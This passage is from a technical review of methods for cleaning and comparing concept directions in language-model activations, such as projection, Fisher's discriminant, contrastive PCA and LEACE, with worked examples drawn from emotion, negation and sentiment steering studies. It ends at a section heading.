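With both shares at 0.89 and c at 0.643, the formula gives 0.96, as in Gemma-3-4B. In Gemma-3-1B, the outlier was large in some languages and negligible in others. With shares of 0.002 and 0.527 and c at 0.642, the formula gives 0.47. An outlier can therefore make two differences look less similar as well as more similar.

Subtraction would have removed the coordinate if its value had been the same with and without negation. Even a small relative change in a large coordinate can dominate the difference. If one coordinate goes from 10,000 to 10,100 while 2,500 others change by 1 each, that coordinate accounts for 80% of the squared length of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues leave open why the value changed.

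The outlier had almost no effect on the model's output. The researchers steered the translations by adding each direction to insert a negation and subtracting it to remove one. Zeroing the outlier changed the success rates by less than one percentage point on average and by four at most. They then rescaled each direction to its original length, which roughly tripled the other coordinates in the two larger models. The results show that steering works without the outlier, but the test compared the two versions at different effective strengths.

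The remaining cosine of about 0.65 seems to reflect a real overlap. The English direction inserted negations into translations from the other languages in 48–100% of cases, depending on the model and language, and removed them in 77–99%. Random directions of the same length inserted no negations in the typical run and removed them in at most 8% of cases. Their cosines with the negation directions were at most 0.06. Subtracting the negation direction also reversed the meaning of 30 of 44 translations that expressed negation without "not", for example by changing "unwilling" to "want". Sentence length and the word "not" would not explain these reversals.

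### When the concepts really overlap

Related concepts can also share a direction. For example, anger and surprise both involve high arousal, so a model may represent both partly with a direction for arousal. The equation at the start of this section is the same whether $a_i$ measures arousal or the number of tokens, so the vectors alone aren't enough to tell which one it measures. That requires new data or an intervention.

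| Possible source | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance differences in strength | Build the directions from separate texts | The leftover changes size and often sign |
| Length, format or another confound | Vary the confound independently of the classes | The overlap shrinks |
| A common baseline | Use separate baseline texts, then a different kind of baseline | The cosines change |
| One long vector or outlier coordinate | Scale the vectors to equal length and zero the outlier | The dominant component or high cosine disappears |
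| Overlap between the concepts | Steer with the direction for one and measure both | Both concepts change, and the overlap survives the other tests |

In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) found a mixture of these causes in Moshi, an open model that listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli built directions for angry, happy, surprised and sad speech from 800 recordings of each emotion by the same ten speakers, subtracting the mean for neutral speech. After all four were scaled to length 1, their leading common direction accounted for 61–64% of their total squared length, compared with the 25% expected if they were perpendicular. At layer 24, the angry, happy and surprised directions had cosines of 0.89 to 0.94 with this common direction, while the sad direction had a cosine of only 0.245.

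When Kuli compared emotion directions built from different speakers, their similarity fell by about a third. Kuli attributes this drop to speaker identity, though the separate neutral recordings and smaller samples probably contributed. The cosine between anger and surprise was still 0.60, while two estimates of anger from different speakers reached only 0.65. *From Stories to Features* (2026) made a similar comparison for 1,036 concepts, using separate halves of its stories, and could still tell closely related concepts apart.

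The overlap also affected the model's speech. When Kuli added the anger direction, an emotion classifier gave the resulting speech an average probability of 0.33 for happy and 0.18 for angry. Removing half of the shared direction from the vector raised the probability of angry to 0.29, so the original vector contained too much of it. Removing all of it lowered the probability to 0.02. This suggests that the shared direction helps make speech sound angry, but the full removal also deleted most of the vector, and rescaling the rest amplified any noise in it. The study used one classifier and no human listeners.

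Steering across different kinds of data is a stronger test because it changes many of the possible confounds at once. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with eight concepts, such as happy versus sad, each with one vector built from pairs of texts and another from pairs of images. Each pair stays within one medium, so any constant gap between text and image activations cancels. In the model UniAR, steering at the middle layers, text vectors had 84% as much effect on images as image vectors did, and image vectors had 74% as much effect on text as text vectors did. Vectors with a higher cosine tended to transfer better. Transfer sometimes worked much better in one direction than the other. Across models and layers, vectors for object size recovered 112% of the usual effect when moved from text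 to images, but only 32% when moved from images to text.

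## What is gained by projecting out further directions?

Subtracting a mean takes the same vector away from every text, so it can't remove a direction whose strength varies from text to text. Projecting the direction out does remove it, because the amount taken away depends on how much of the direction each vector contains. Projection also removes any class difference along that direction.

### The operation

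Let the columns of a matrix U be the directions to remove, each of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another. The cleaned version of a vector v is

$$v' = (I - UU^\top)\,v$$

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The product $U^\top v$ lists how far v extends along each direction, and multiplying by U turns those amounts back into a vector, which the formula subtracts from v.

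Suppose one text has the vector v = (5, 5, 1), and the direction to project out is u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The amount of v along u is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7u = (4.2, 5.6, 0) leaves (0.8, −0.6, 1), which is perpendicular to u. A second text that differs only in having ten more units of u has the vector (11, 13, 1). Its amount along u is 17, and subtracting 17u also leaves (0.8, −0.6, 1). Subtracting the same fixed vector from both would have kept the ten-unit difference.

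The directions have to be perpendicular. If the same direction appeared in two columns, the formula would subtract it twice and leave it in the vector with its sign reversed. Principal components are perpendicular by construction, but a set of mean vectors, for example, has to be made perpendicular first.

Most studies clean the class vectors and leave the activations alone. The choice makes no difference when scoring texts. If $P = I - UU^\top$, then $x\cdot(Pv) = (Px)\cdot v$, so scoring a raw activation with a cleaned vector gives the same result as scoring a cleaned activation with a raw vector. The choice does matter for steering, because adding a cleaned vector leaves the activations' component along $U$ in place.

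Projecting out principal components doesn't replace subtracting a mean. The components describe how texts differ from their average, and the average itself may lie in a different direction. A cleaned emotion vector can therefore still have a large dot product with the constant vector b, which adds a fixed amount to every score for that emotion. Hollowell seems to have run into this problem when scoring 12 scenarios with the cleaned Gemma 2 27B vectors. The highest-scoring emotion was never the right one. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average score over the scenarios, the right emotion was among the top 15 in all 12. Hollowell tried the subtraction only after the planned test had failed, and so treats the result as a clue rather than a finding.

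### From word vectors to emotion vectors

The method goes back to Mu and Viswanath (2018), who subtracted the common mean from word vectors and then removed the top few principal components. According to *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), which tested similar corrections on transformers, Mu and Viswanath suggested removing about d/100 components from vectors with d coordinates, or three when d is 300. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) applies the same steps to whole sentences. In both cases, the method computes the components from the same vectors it corrects, and it assumes that the directions of greatest variance are a nuisance.

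The recipe that Sofroniew and colleagues used for emotion vectors in 2026 takes the components from separate, neutral text instead. Hollowell followed it as closely as the published description allowed:

1. Average the activations within each story from the 50th token on, then across the stories for each emotion.
2. Subtract the grand mean over all the emotions.
3. Compute the principal components of the model's activations on neutral text, and keep the smallest number of leading components that together explain 50% of the variance.
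4. Project these components out of every emotion vector.

The third step assumes that variation among texts without emotion cannot be emotional. If neutral texts differ strongly along some direction, such as length or subject, that direction is a likely source of noise in emotion scores. The step can only find directions along which the neutral texts vary, so if they all had the same length, a direction for length would not appear among their components.

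Other groups have kept the 50% threshold and changed the rest of the procedure. Van der Ben and colleagues applied the projection to the raw averages without first subtracting a grand mean, which probably left most of b in their vectors. This would not have affected their main results, because they then ran PCA on the vectors, and standard PCA subtracts the mean.

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, extended the recipe to images by averaging over all the positions that represent a picture. Adding a cleaned emotion vector while the model Qwen3-VL processed an image of a face raised the log-probability of that emotion's name by 4.96 and lowered those of the five other emotions by 1.43 on average. This shows that the cleaned vectors work. Measuring how much the cleaning contributed requires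 comparing them with the raw vectors.

### Small changes in Gemma 2

Hollowell made that comparison for 171 emotions and 205,200 stories. The neutral set was 500 dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, on the same 100 topics as the stories. The prompt for these dialogues ruled out any expression of feeling, including pleasantries such as "Great question!". Projecting out the neutral components removed 18% of the variance of the raw emotion vectors. A vector that loses 18% of its squared length still has a cosine of 0.91 with the original, so most of the vectors can't have changed direction much.

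The table gives the correlations between the leading components of the 171 vectors and human ratings. For the embedding rows, Hollowell averaged the vectors that the model looks up before its first layer.

| Human rating and component | Raw vectors | Cleaned vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness, first component, layer 31 | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| Arousal, second component, layer 31 | 0.619 | 0.668 |
| Pleasantness, first component, embeddings | 0.378 | 0.479 |
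| Arousal, second component, embeddings | 0.282 | 0.179 |

At layer 31 both correlations rise, by 0.04 and 0.05. Only 45 emotions have ratings, and Hollowell's 95% intervals for the cleaned values run from 0.54 to 0.85 for pleasantness and from 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. A paired comparison would be more precise than these intervals suggest, but the gains are small either way. In the embeddings, cleaning raises the correlation for pleasantness and lowers it for arousal. The raw vectors evidently already contain the map of emotions, and cleaning adjusts it slightly.

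The design of the experiment may explain why projecting out further directions gained so little. Every emotion had stories on the same topics, and the averages left out the first tokens, so most nuisance directions should have had nearly the same average strength for every emotion. Subtracting the grand mean would then already cancel them.

These correlations also test only how the vectors lie relative to one another, whereas the cleaning was done because irrelevant properties of a text can influence its projection onto a raw vector. A nuisance direction that barely changes the vectors' relative positions can still ruin the scores of individual texts. Suppose two class means differ by 1 unit along a nuisance direction u and by 2 units along a mood direction. The difference vector is (1, 2), and u accounts for 20% of its squared length, about the share that Hollowell removed. Suppose also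 that texts within each class have a standard deviation of 100 along u and 1 along mood. Scoring texts by their dot product with (1, 2) gives a gap of 5 between the class means and a standard deviation of about 100, so the AUC is 0.51 if the scores are normally distributed. With u projected out, the vector is (0, 2), the gap is 4, the standard deviation is 2, and the AUC is 0.92.

### One dominant direction in Qwen2.5

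Khan and colleagues' study of two small Qwen2.5 models looks much like this example. They built vectors for eight emotions from Reddit comments, took components from 12,810 neutral comments, and compared raw and cleaned vectors in every later test. At the layers they chose for these tests, the first neutral component alone explained 99.74% of the variance in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 99.12% in the 3-billion-parameter model, so cleaning meant projecting out a single direction.

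Khan and colleagues did not identify this direction. It is probably the massive activation at the first token, since they averaged over all the tokens of each comment and Li and Subramani had found very large values in a Qwen2.5 model of intermediate size. The first token has less weight in the average of a longer comment, so the averages would vary mainly with length. If this explanation is right, leaving the first token out of the average would have achieved much of what the projection did.

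The study also tested how the emotion vectors relate to sentiment. The researchers built a valence direction by subtracting the average vector of four unpleasant emotions from that of four pleasant ones. They compared it with a sentiment direction, the difference of means between texts labelled positive and negative, in two datasets, TweetEval (tweets) and SST-2 (sentences from film reviews).

| Measure | 0.5B, raw | 0.5B, cleaned | 3B, raw | 3B, cleaned |
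|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for detecting emotions, mean over layers | 0.616 | 0.883 | 0.611 | 0.891 |
| Cosine of valence with sentiment, TweetEval | 0.076 | 0.717 | 0.166 | 0.664 |
| Cosine of valence with sentiment, SST-2 | 0.041 | 0.599 | 0.232 | 0.551 |
| Share of sentiment direction in emotion space, TweetEval | 59.4% | 66.9% | 57.4% | 62.9% |
| Share of sentiment direction in emotion space, SST-2 | 49.5% | 50.2% | 40.9% | 40.5% |
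| Accuracy of sentiment probe, TweetEval | 88.7% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| Accuracy of sentiment probe, SST-2 | 81.9% | 81.8% | 79.1% | 78.2% |

The first row has the clearest result. On 879 held-out comments, the raw vectors barely distinguished one emotion from the other seven, while the cleaned vectors distinguished them well. Each figure is an average over all layers, so the choice of layer can't explain the gain. The other rows use one layer per model, which Khan and colleagues chose by how well the cleaned vectors detected emotions, so these results may somewhat favour the cleaned vectors.

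The cosine with sentiment also rises sharply, but the share of the sentiment direction that lies within the emotion space (the set of all weighted sums of the eight emotion vectors) hardly changes. The square root of this share is the highest cosine that any vector in the space can have with the sentiment direction. For the smaller model's raw vectors on TweetEval, it is √0.594, or 0.77, so the raw emotion vectors could be combined to match sentiment well. The plain average of pleasant minus unpleasant emotions had a cosine of only 0.076, presumably because most of its length lay along the neutral component.

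### Why a trained probe gains nothing

The last two rows of the table are for a probe trained to predict each text's sentiment from its eight emotion scores. Cleaning the vectors didn't help the probe. The scores were informative with or without cleaning, since probes on random directions reached only 53–54% on TweetEval. A probe on the full activations reached 92–93%.

A trained probe has no use for the cleaning because it can cancel the nuisance direction by itself. Write a for a text's strength along u and m for its mood. Suppose the raw joy vector gives the score a + 2m and the raw sadness vector gives 2a − 2m. Either score on its own mostly measures a. But twice the first minus the second is

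$$2(a+2m)-(2a-2m) = 6m$$

and a has disappeared. For a = 100, a happy text with m = 1 scores 102 and 198, while an unhappy one with m = −1 scores 98 and 202. The weights 2 and −1 turn these pairs into 6 and −6. Training finds such weights whenever there are at least two scores that contain a and mood in different proportions. The AUC test and the plain valence average use fixed weights, so they can't make this correction.

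The same reasoning applies to the study's more practical test. Khan and colleagues trained classifiers to correct the models' own sentiment judgments, using the models' preference for "positive" over "negative" together with the emotion scores. For the smaller model on TweetEval, accuracy rose from 85.9% with the preference alone to 92.1% when either raw or cleaned scores were added. They then applied the classifiers without retraining to 20,000 Amazon reviews. Accuracy with raw and cleaned scores differed by at most 0.3 percentage points, and adding raw scores to the preference changed accuracy by between −0.30 and +1.58 points.

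Cleaning can help a great deal when a study uses each vector on its own, as in detection by projection or in a map of cosines. It should make little difference when a classifier trained on labelled texts uses all the scores together.

### Steering and ablation

Steering also uses a vector on its own. Khan and colleagues added or subtracted the valence direction at every token of the text, at 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the length of the token's activation. They measured the sentiment margin, the log-probability of the answer "positive" minus that of "negative". The table gives half the difference in margin between adding and subtracting at 5%, alongside the results for 50 random directions.

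| Model and dataset | Raw valence | Cleaned valence | Sentiment direction | Random, median | Random, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, SST-2 | 0.101 | 0.799 | 1.185 | 0.042 | 0.219 |
| 3B, SST-2 | 0.342 | 1.208 | 2.326 | 0.140 | 0.473 |
| 0.5B, TweetEval | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.398 | 0.057 | 0.187 |
| 3B, TweetEval | 0.276 | 1.214 | 1.305 | 0.136 | 0.590 |

Raw valence had about twice the effect of a typical random direction, but in every setting at least one of the 50 random directions had a larger effect. Cleaned valence beat all 50 in every setting and at every strength, and on TweetEval it came close to the direction built from sentiment labels. All the vectors were added at the same length, so a raw vector that lies mostly along the neutral component adds little valence. The raw vector had 13–29% of the cleaned vector's effect, as we would expect if the neutral component had little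 effect on the margin. A larger multiplier might make up for the difference, but it would also push the model further along the neutral component.

Conversely, the study's ablation experiments removed emotion from the activations by projecting out the whole emotion space, which has at most seven dimensions, at every token of the text. On TweetEval, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 87.2% to 77.8% when the raw space was removed and to 78.5% when the cleaned one was. The larger model's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 77.8% and 80.5%, respectively. Removing seven random dimensions lowered accuracy by less than one point.

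This comparison exaggerates the role of emotion, because the random removals changed the activations much less. Removing an emotion space took away between 3.9% and 8.1% of the activations' squared length on average, against 0.8% and 0.35% for random spaces. Khan and colleagues therefore also ran an energy-matched version. For each text, they removed only a fraction β of the emotion component, chosen to make the change as large as that from removing a random space. The squared size of the change grows with β², so the averages above imply that β was typically between about 0.2 and 0.4.

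| Model and dataset | Extra loss, raw space | Extra loss, cleaned space |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, TweetEval | 2.39 points | 2.23 points |
| 3B, TweetEval | 1.10 points | 1.19 points |
| 0.5B, SST-2 | 0.66 points | 0.15 points |
| 3B, SST-2 | 0.57 points | 0.40 points |

Each figure is the accuracy lost beyond the loss from random removal. After the researchers corrected for eight comparisons, all four TweetEval results remained significant but none of the SST-2 results did. For the larger model, a second method of correction gave TweetEval intervals that included zero. The researchers call both analyses exploratory, partly because they had already inspected the TweetEval sample.

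Removing the raw space hurt performance on TweetEval almost as much as removing the cleaned space. This fits the probe results, since a space contains all the combinations of its vectors, including those in which the neutral component cancels. The experiment suggests that the models use something in the emotion space to judge tweets, but it may not be emotion, because the space also contains 57–67% of the TweetEval sentiment direction. Removing seven random dimensions is also a weak control when activations vary mainly along a few directions.

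### Zeroing and rescaling coordinates

If the nuisance lies in a few fixed coordinates, as massive activations do, one simpler correction is to set those coordinates to zero, as Nguyen and colleagues did with the largest coordinate of their negation directions. This is also a projection, with the chosen coordinate axes as the columns of U. It needs no neutral text, but it removes a nuisance completely only if the nuisance lies entirely along those axes. In the example with u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), zeroing the second coordinate removes 64% of the squared length of u and leaves the rest in the first coordinate.

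*All Bark and No Bite* looks at models in which a few coordinates with large means and high variance "completely dominate cosine similarity". One remedy it considers is standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose the strength along u varies with a standard deviation of 100, and a third coordinate carries mood with a standard deviation of 1. The three coordinates then have standard deviations of 60, 80 and 1. Standardising sets all three to 1, so mood counts as much as either of the other two. The first two coordinates still rise and fall together, so the nuisance remains, but its variance falls from 10,000 times that of mood to twice that of mood.

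However, standardisation also enlarges coordinates that contain only noise. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) makes this objection and proposes looking for directions that vary more in the target data than in a background dataset without the signal of interest. The neutral-text recipe is a cruder version of the same idea, since it deletes the leading background directions whether or not the target data also vary along them.

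Another remedy in *All Bark and No Bite* is to replace each value in a vector with its rank before computing a similarity. In a vector of 896 numbers, a largest value of 8,000 becomes 896, and the second largest value becomes 895. This requires no statistics from other texts. But the outlying coordinates still tend to take the top or bottom ranks in every vector, so they keep a small influence.

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
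|---|---|---|
| Projecting out components of the same data | No labels or extra text | May delete the class difference |
| Projecting out components of neutral text | Neutral text that varies in the same irrelevant ways | Neutral text may vary along the concept |
| Zeroing outlier coordinates | A way to identify the outliers | Misses nuisances spread over many coordinates |
| Standardising each coordinate | Means and standard deviations from a sample | Enlarges noise; leaves correlated coordinates in place |
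| Ranking the values in each vector | Nothing | Discards the sizes of the values |

### Removing too much

The first method in the table is the riskiest for recovering classes. In the opening example of four stories, the first principal component was the shared diagonal, with 80% of the variance, and projecting it out would isolate mood. If the gap between sad and joyful stories were three times as wide, mood would have more variance than the diagonal, so projecting out the first component would remove mood and leave the nuisance diagonal.

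More generally, when two equally large classes have means a distance D apart, their separation adds D²/4 to the variance along the line between the means, so this method is most likely to remove the difference between classes that are well separated. In the running example, with means 1.41 apart and scatter of length 15 spread over 4,096 dimensions, the variance along that line is about ten times that in any other direction. The first component would therefore lie close to the line, and removing it would lower the AUC from 1.000 to 0.5.

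Removing top components is even riskier with class means, because averaging has already cancelled most of the scatter within each class. The first two components of Hollowell's 171 cleaned vectors accounted for 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance, and they correspond to pleasantness and arousal. Removing them would delete the study's main findings.

Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025) argue in *Compression Hacking* that the leading components of language-model representations contain the core of the meaning. They base this on how quickly the variance falls from one component to the next, which is weak evidence about what the components mean. They flatten the variances instead of deleting components. At their default setting, each variance becomes 10% of its old value plus 90% of the largest one, so variances of 100 and 1 become 100 and 90.1. They developed this method for a measure of how capable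 a model is, and whether it helps recover differences between classes is an open question.

Components taken from neutral text are less likely to contain the concept, but they still can. For example, neutral customer-service messages might vary mainly in urgency, and a direction for urgency probably overlaps with arousal. If the class-specific part has a cosine of c with a removed direction, it loses a share c² of its squared length, so a cosine of 0.5 removes a quarter of it. Hollowell screened the neutral dialogues for emotional content, but cleaning still weakened the arousal correlation in the embeddings. Khan and colleagues' probes lost 0.1 to 0.9 points of accuracy after cleaning in all four settings. Both effects are small enough to be chance, but removing a little of the concept would also produce them.

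The 18% that Hollowell removed is also inconclusive. If each of the 500 dialogues supplied one averaged vector, the dialogues yield at most 499 components. Projecting out 499 random directions in a 4,608-dimensional space would remove about 11% of a vector's squared length, so the emotion vectors seem to overlap with neutral variation more than random vectors would. This could be because they contain irrelevant variation, or because the model represents emotion partly along directions that it uses for many other things.

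The replications inherited the 50% threshold as a convention. In Khan and colleagues' models it hardly matters at the chosen layers, because any threshold up to 99% would select the same single component. Mu and Viswanath's rule would have removed about 9 components from the smaller model and 20 from the larger. But if the dominant component does come from the first token, leaving that token out of the averages would spread the variance over other directions. The 50% rule would then probably remove several of them, with a greater chance of also removing some of the emotion signal. A variance threshold is therefore a poor guide to how much of the class signal is at risk. It is more informative to vary the number of components removed and measure how well the vectors still detect the classes in texts that were not used to build them.

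## How do methods that use labels and covariance separate the classes?

Fisher's linear discriminant (1936) gives each direction a weight, whereas projecting out a direction removes it completely. The discriminant sets these weights by using labelled texts to compare how far apart the classes are along each direction with how much texts within each class vary along it.

### Fisher's direction

Let $\Delta = \mu_1-\mu_2$ be the difference of means. The within-class covariance S describes how the n texts scatter around their own class means:

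$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c\sum_i (h_{c,i}-\mu_c)(h_{c,i}-\mu_c)^\top$$

Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its other entries show which coordinates rise and fall together. The constant vector b cancels in both Δ and S. The separation along a direction w is the gap between the class means divided by the standard deviation within the classes, and Fisher's direction makes it as large as possible:

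$$\text{separation}(w)=\frac{|w\cdot\Delta|}{\sqrt{w^\top S\,w}},\qquad w_{\text{Fisher}}=S^{-1}\Delta$$

Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, and Δ is (2, 1). Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ divides each coordinate of Δ by its variance, which gives (0.02, 1).

| Direction | Gap | Standard deviation | Separation | AUC if bell-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (2, 1) | 5 | 20.02 | 0.25 | 0.570 |
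| Noisy axis projected out, (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.760 |
| Fisher, (0.02, 1) | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.765 |

Nearly all the gain here comes from ignoring the noisy axis, so plain projection does almost as well as Fisher's direction. If the gap on that axis were 20 instead of 2, projection would still give a separation of 1.00, but Fisher's direction would give 2.24, because the noisy axis would then be the more informative one.

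Fisher's direction can also use a coordinate in which the classes do not differ. Suppose Δ is (0, 1), the first coordinate has a variance of 100, and the second contains half of the first plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The difference of means uses only the second coordinate and gives a separation of 0.20. Fisher's direction, (−0.5, 1), subtracts half the first coordinate from the second, which cancels the shared noise and raises the separation to 1.00. Projecting out the nuisance direction (1, 0.5) would have the same effect but would require identifying that direction first.

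### Whitening and logistic regression

Whitening multiplies the activations by the matrix $S^{-1/2}$ so that the variance within the classes is 1 in every direction. Unlike standardising each coordinate, it also removes correlations. In the first example, it divides the first coordinate by 10, which changes Δ from (2, 1) to (0.2, 1). This vector has length 1.02, the same as Fisher's separation. Taking a difference of means after whitening is equivalent to using Fisher's direction on the original activations.

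*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses this equivalence to explain its covariance-corrected probe. The probe gives a text with centred activation x the probability $\sigma(\Delta^\top S^{-1}x)$ of belonging to the first class, where the logistic function σ maps any score to a value between 0 and 1.

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, adjusts w and a in $\sigma(w\cdot x+a)$ to reduce prediction errors on labelled texts. It never computes S. Marks and Tegmark prove that it finds Fisher's direction if both classes are bell-shaped with the same covariance and the data are unlimited. With fewer texts than dimensions, some boundary almost always separates the training texts perfectly. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights then approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the few texts closest to it.

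Marks and Tegmark tested their probes on true and false statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine". They applied the covariance correction only to held-out statements from the training dataset, and used the plain difference of means for every other dataset. This was sensible because statements about cities vary differently from comparisons of numbers, and a correction fitted to one kind of noise can amplify another. The plain difference generalized to new datasets about as well as logistic regression in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, but less well than logistic regression in the 7-billion-parameter model.

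The correction matters only when scatter is uneven. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes that the difference of means has the same direction as Fisher's when scatter is equal in all directions, and stays close to it when the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest is limited. The limit has to be low, because a ratio of 4 guarantees a cosine of at least 0.8 between the two directions, while a ratio of 100 guarantees only 0.2.

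### When there are fewer texts than dimensions

With n texts in K classes, an estimate of S covers at most n − K dimensions. For 100 texts in two classes and 4,096 coordinates, that leaves at least 3,998 perpendicular directions in which the sample shows no scatter, so the estimate has no inverse. The two sample means still differ along some of these directions, if only by chance, so there is always a direction that separates the training texts perfectly but may not separate new ones. Having slightly more texts than dimensions doesn't solve the problem, because the smallest variances are badly underestimated. If a direction's true variance is 1 and the estimate is 0.01, inversion makes the weight of that direction 100 times too large.

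The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes S with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

$$\hat S = (1-\zeta)\,S + \zeta\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{d}\,I$$

Here tr(S)/d is the average variance over the d coordinates, and ζ lies between 0 and 1. At ζ = 0 the result is Fisher's direction, and at ζ = 1 it is the plain difference of means. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) applies shrinkage to activations from true and false reasoning, and sets ζ with the Ledoit–Wolf estimator, which calculates it from the data.

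Too much shrinkage brings the noise back. In the two-coordinate example, the separation falls from 1.02 at ζ = 0.01 to 0.78 at 0.1 and 0.34 at 0.5. The drop is especially large there because the noisy coordinate inflates the average variance. Massive activations could have the same effect in a real model, which is one reason to leave out the first token when estimating S.

Pooling the scatter of all the classes also helps. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) classifies short texts with very few examples per class. It pools because, when a class has two examples, their deviations from the class mean are exact opposites, so a separate covariance for that class covers only one direction. One of its datasets has 77 categories of questions from bank customers, and the pooled deviations cover up to 77 directions.

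### Contrastive PCA

Contrastive PCA works without class labels. It compares a target dataset that contains the classes with a background dataset that varies in the same irrelevant ways. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* takes the leading eigenvectors of

$$C_X-\alpha\, C_Y$$

where $C_X$ and $C_Y$ are the covariance matrices of the target and the background. These are the directions with the highest target variance after subtracting α times the background variance. In one demonstration, the target was 5,000 images of handwritten 0s and 1s superimposed on pictures of grass, and the background was 5,000 other pictures of grass. Ordinary PCA mixed up the two digits, while contrastive PCA with α = 2 separated them into two clusters. Pictures of bikes or the sky worked about as well as a background, so the match can be loose.

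The method is closely related to Fisher's. For two equally large classes with the same covariance S and a difference of means Δ, the target covariance is $S+\tfrac14\Delta\Delta^\top$. If the background also has covariance S, as when all its texts come from one class, then α = 1 leaves only $\tfrac14\Delta\Delta^\top$, and the leading direction is the difference of means. As α increases above 1, the direction tilts away from noisy axes and towards Fisher's direction, which it reaches at α = 1.26 in the two-coordinate example.

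Beyond that point it keeps tilting towards directions with little background variance, whether or not the classes differ there. *Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset* (2021) describes this failure. Suppose one direction has a variance of 5 in the target and 1 in the background, while another has 0.5 in the target and 0 in the background. The second ranks higher once α exceeds 4.5, although the target hardly varies along it. The original paper uses 40 values of α between 0.1 and 1,000 and presents a few that give distinct results, so the analyst still has to decide which one shows the structure of interest.

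### Erasing a labelled nuisance

Sometimes the labels describe the nuisance, such as a text's format or source. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes such a label from the activations. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess at a label, under any convex measure of error, exactly when all the label's groups have the same mean. Their formula equalises the means with the smallest possible average squared change:

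$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\bar x)$$

Here $\bar x$ is the overall mean and W whitens the activations using their total covariance Σ. P projects onto the whitened directions that correlate with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. For a label with two groups whose means differ by $\Delta_z$, this simplifies to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\Delta_z^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\bar x)}{\Delta_z^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_z}\;\Delta_z$$

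The fraction uses Fisher's direction to estimate how much of the nuisance a text contains. The formula then subtracts that amount along the difference of means.

Suppose the nuisance label has $\Delta_z = (2, 1)$, the coordinates have within-group variances of 100 and 1 as before, and a text lies at (10, 0) from the overall mean. Both methods make the group means equal, but plain projection moves the text by 8.9 units, while LEACE moves it by 0.43. Plain projection moves it further because it treats ordinary scatter on the first axis as part of the nuisance.

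Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies, using the activations of BERT, an older language model. After LEACE erased gender information, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy for profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA-7B, which raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. A similar method that doesn't adjust for correlated features raised it to 3.24, which would have made part-of-speech information look more important to the model than it is.

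Like plain projection, LEACE removes any part of the class difference that overlaps with the nuisance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) discusses a variant, SPLINCE, that preserves the covariance between the activations and the label of interest.

The same paper points out that a linear score can still have an informative AUC when the group means are equal. If every text in one group scores 0, while 90% of the other group score 1 and 10% score −9, both means are 0 but the AUC is 0.9. Information can also remain within subsets of the data. Suppose news scores one unit above fiction among sad texts and one unit below it among joyful texts. The overall means are equal, so LEACE changes nothing, but genre is still easy to predict from the score within either mood.

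| Method | Data needed | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Class labels | Noisy directions dominate the scores |
| Fisher's discriminant, or whitening first | Class labels and a good estimate of S | S is unstable with few texts, or differs in new data |
| Logistic regression | Class labels and a penalty on large weights | It fits chance differences and confounds |
| Contrastive PCA | Target and background datasets | A large α selects directions that hardly vary |
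| LEACE | Nuisance labels and a good estimate of Σ | It removes class information that overlaps with the nuisance |

### A signal outside the leading components

*Fresh in memory* shows that a trained probe can separate classes when their averages look alike and PCA finds no difference. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in succession, each containing questions and answers about different famous people, with random strings in place of their names. They then asked the model what a string meant and recorded its activations. A logistic regression probe could tell strings in the first dataset from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, including for strings it had not seen in training.

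The overlap described earlier comes from a simpler version with two datasets. At the last token of the question, in a late layer, the average cosine was 0.516 within the older group, 0.413 within the newer group and 0.457 between the two. If every activation is scaled to length 1, the identity for average cosines gives a cosine of about 0.99 between the group means. The groups overlap along the first two principal components, each of which explained less than 7% of the variance.

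In the six-dataset version, the paper's plots show the groups better separated along the logistic-regression direction than along the difference of means. Fisher's formula predicts this when noise is uneven, but the paper doesn't quantify the improvement.

If the 16,000 people were divided evenly among the six datasets, the probe also had about twice as many training examples (roughly 4,300) as coordinates (2,048). Accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the labels or used a model without the fine-tuning, so the result isn't an artefact of fitting many weights.

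It is less clear what the direction represents. The researchers matched the two groups on the length of the activations and five other simple statistics, and at most token positions this lowered accuracy no more than discarding the same number of examples at random. But after 30 more rounds of training on all the data mixed together, when the model had seen every dataset equally recently, a probe still reached about 63% accuracy. "Recency" is therefore only an approximate name for the signal.

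### Detection compared with steering

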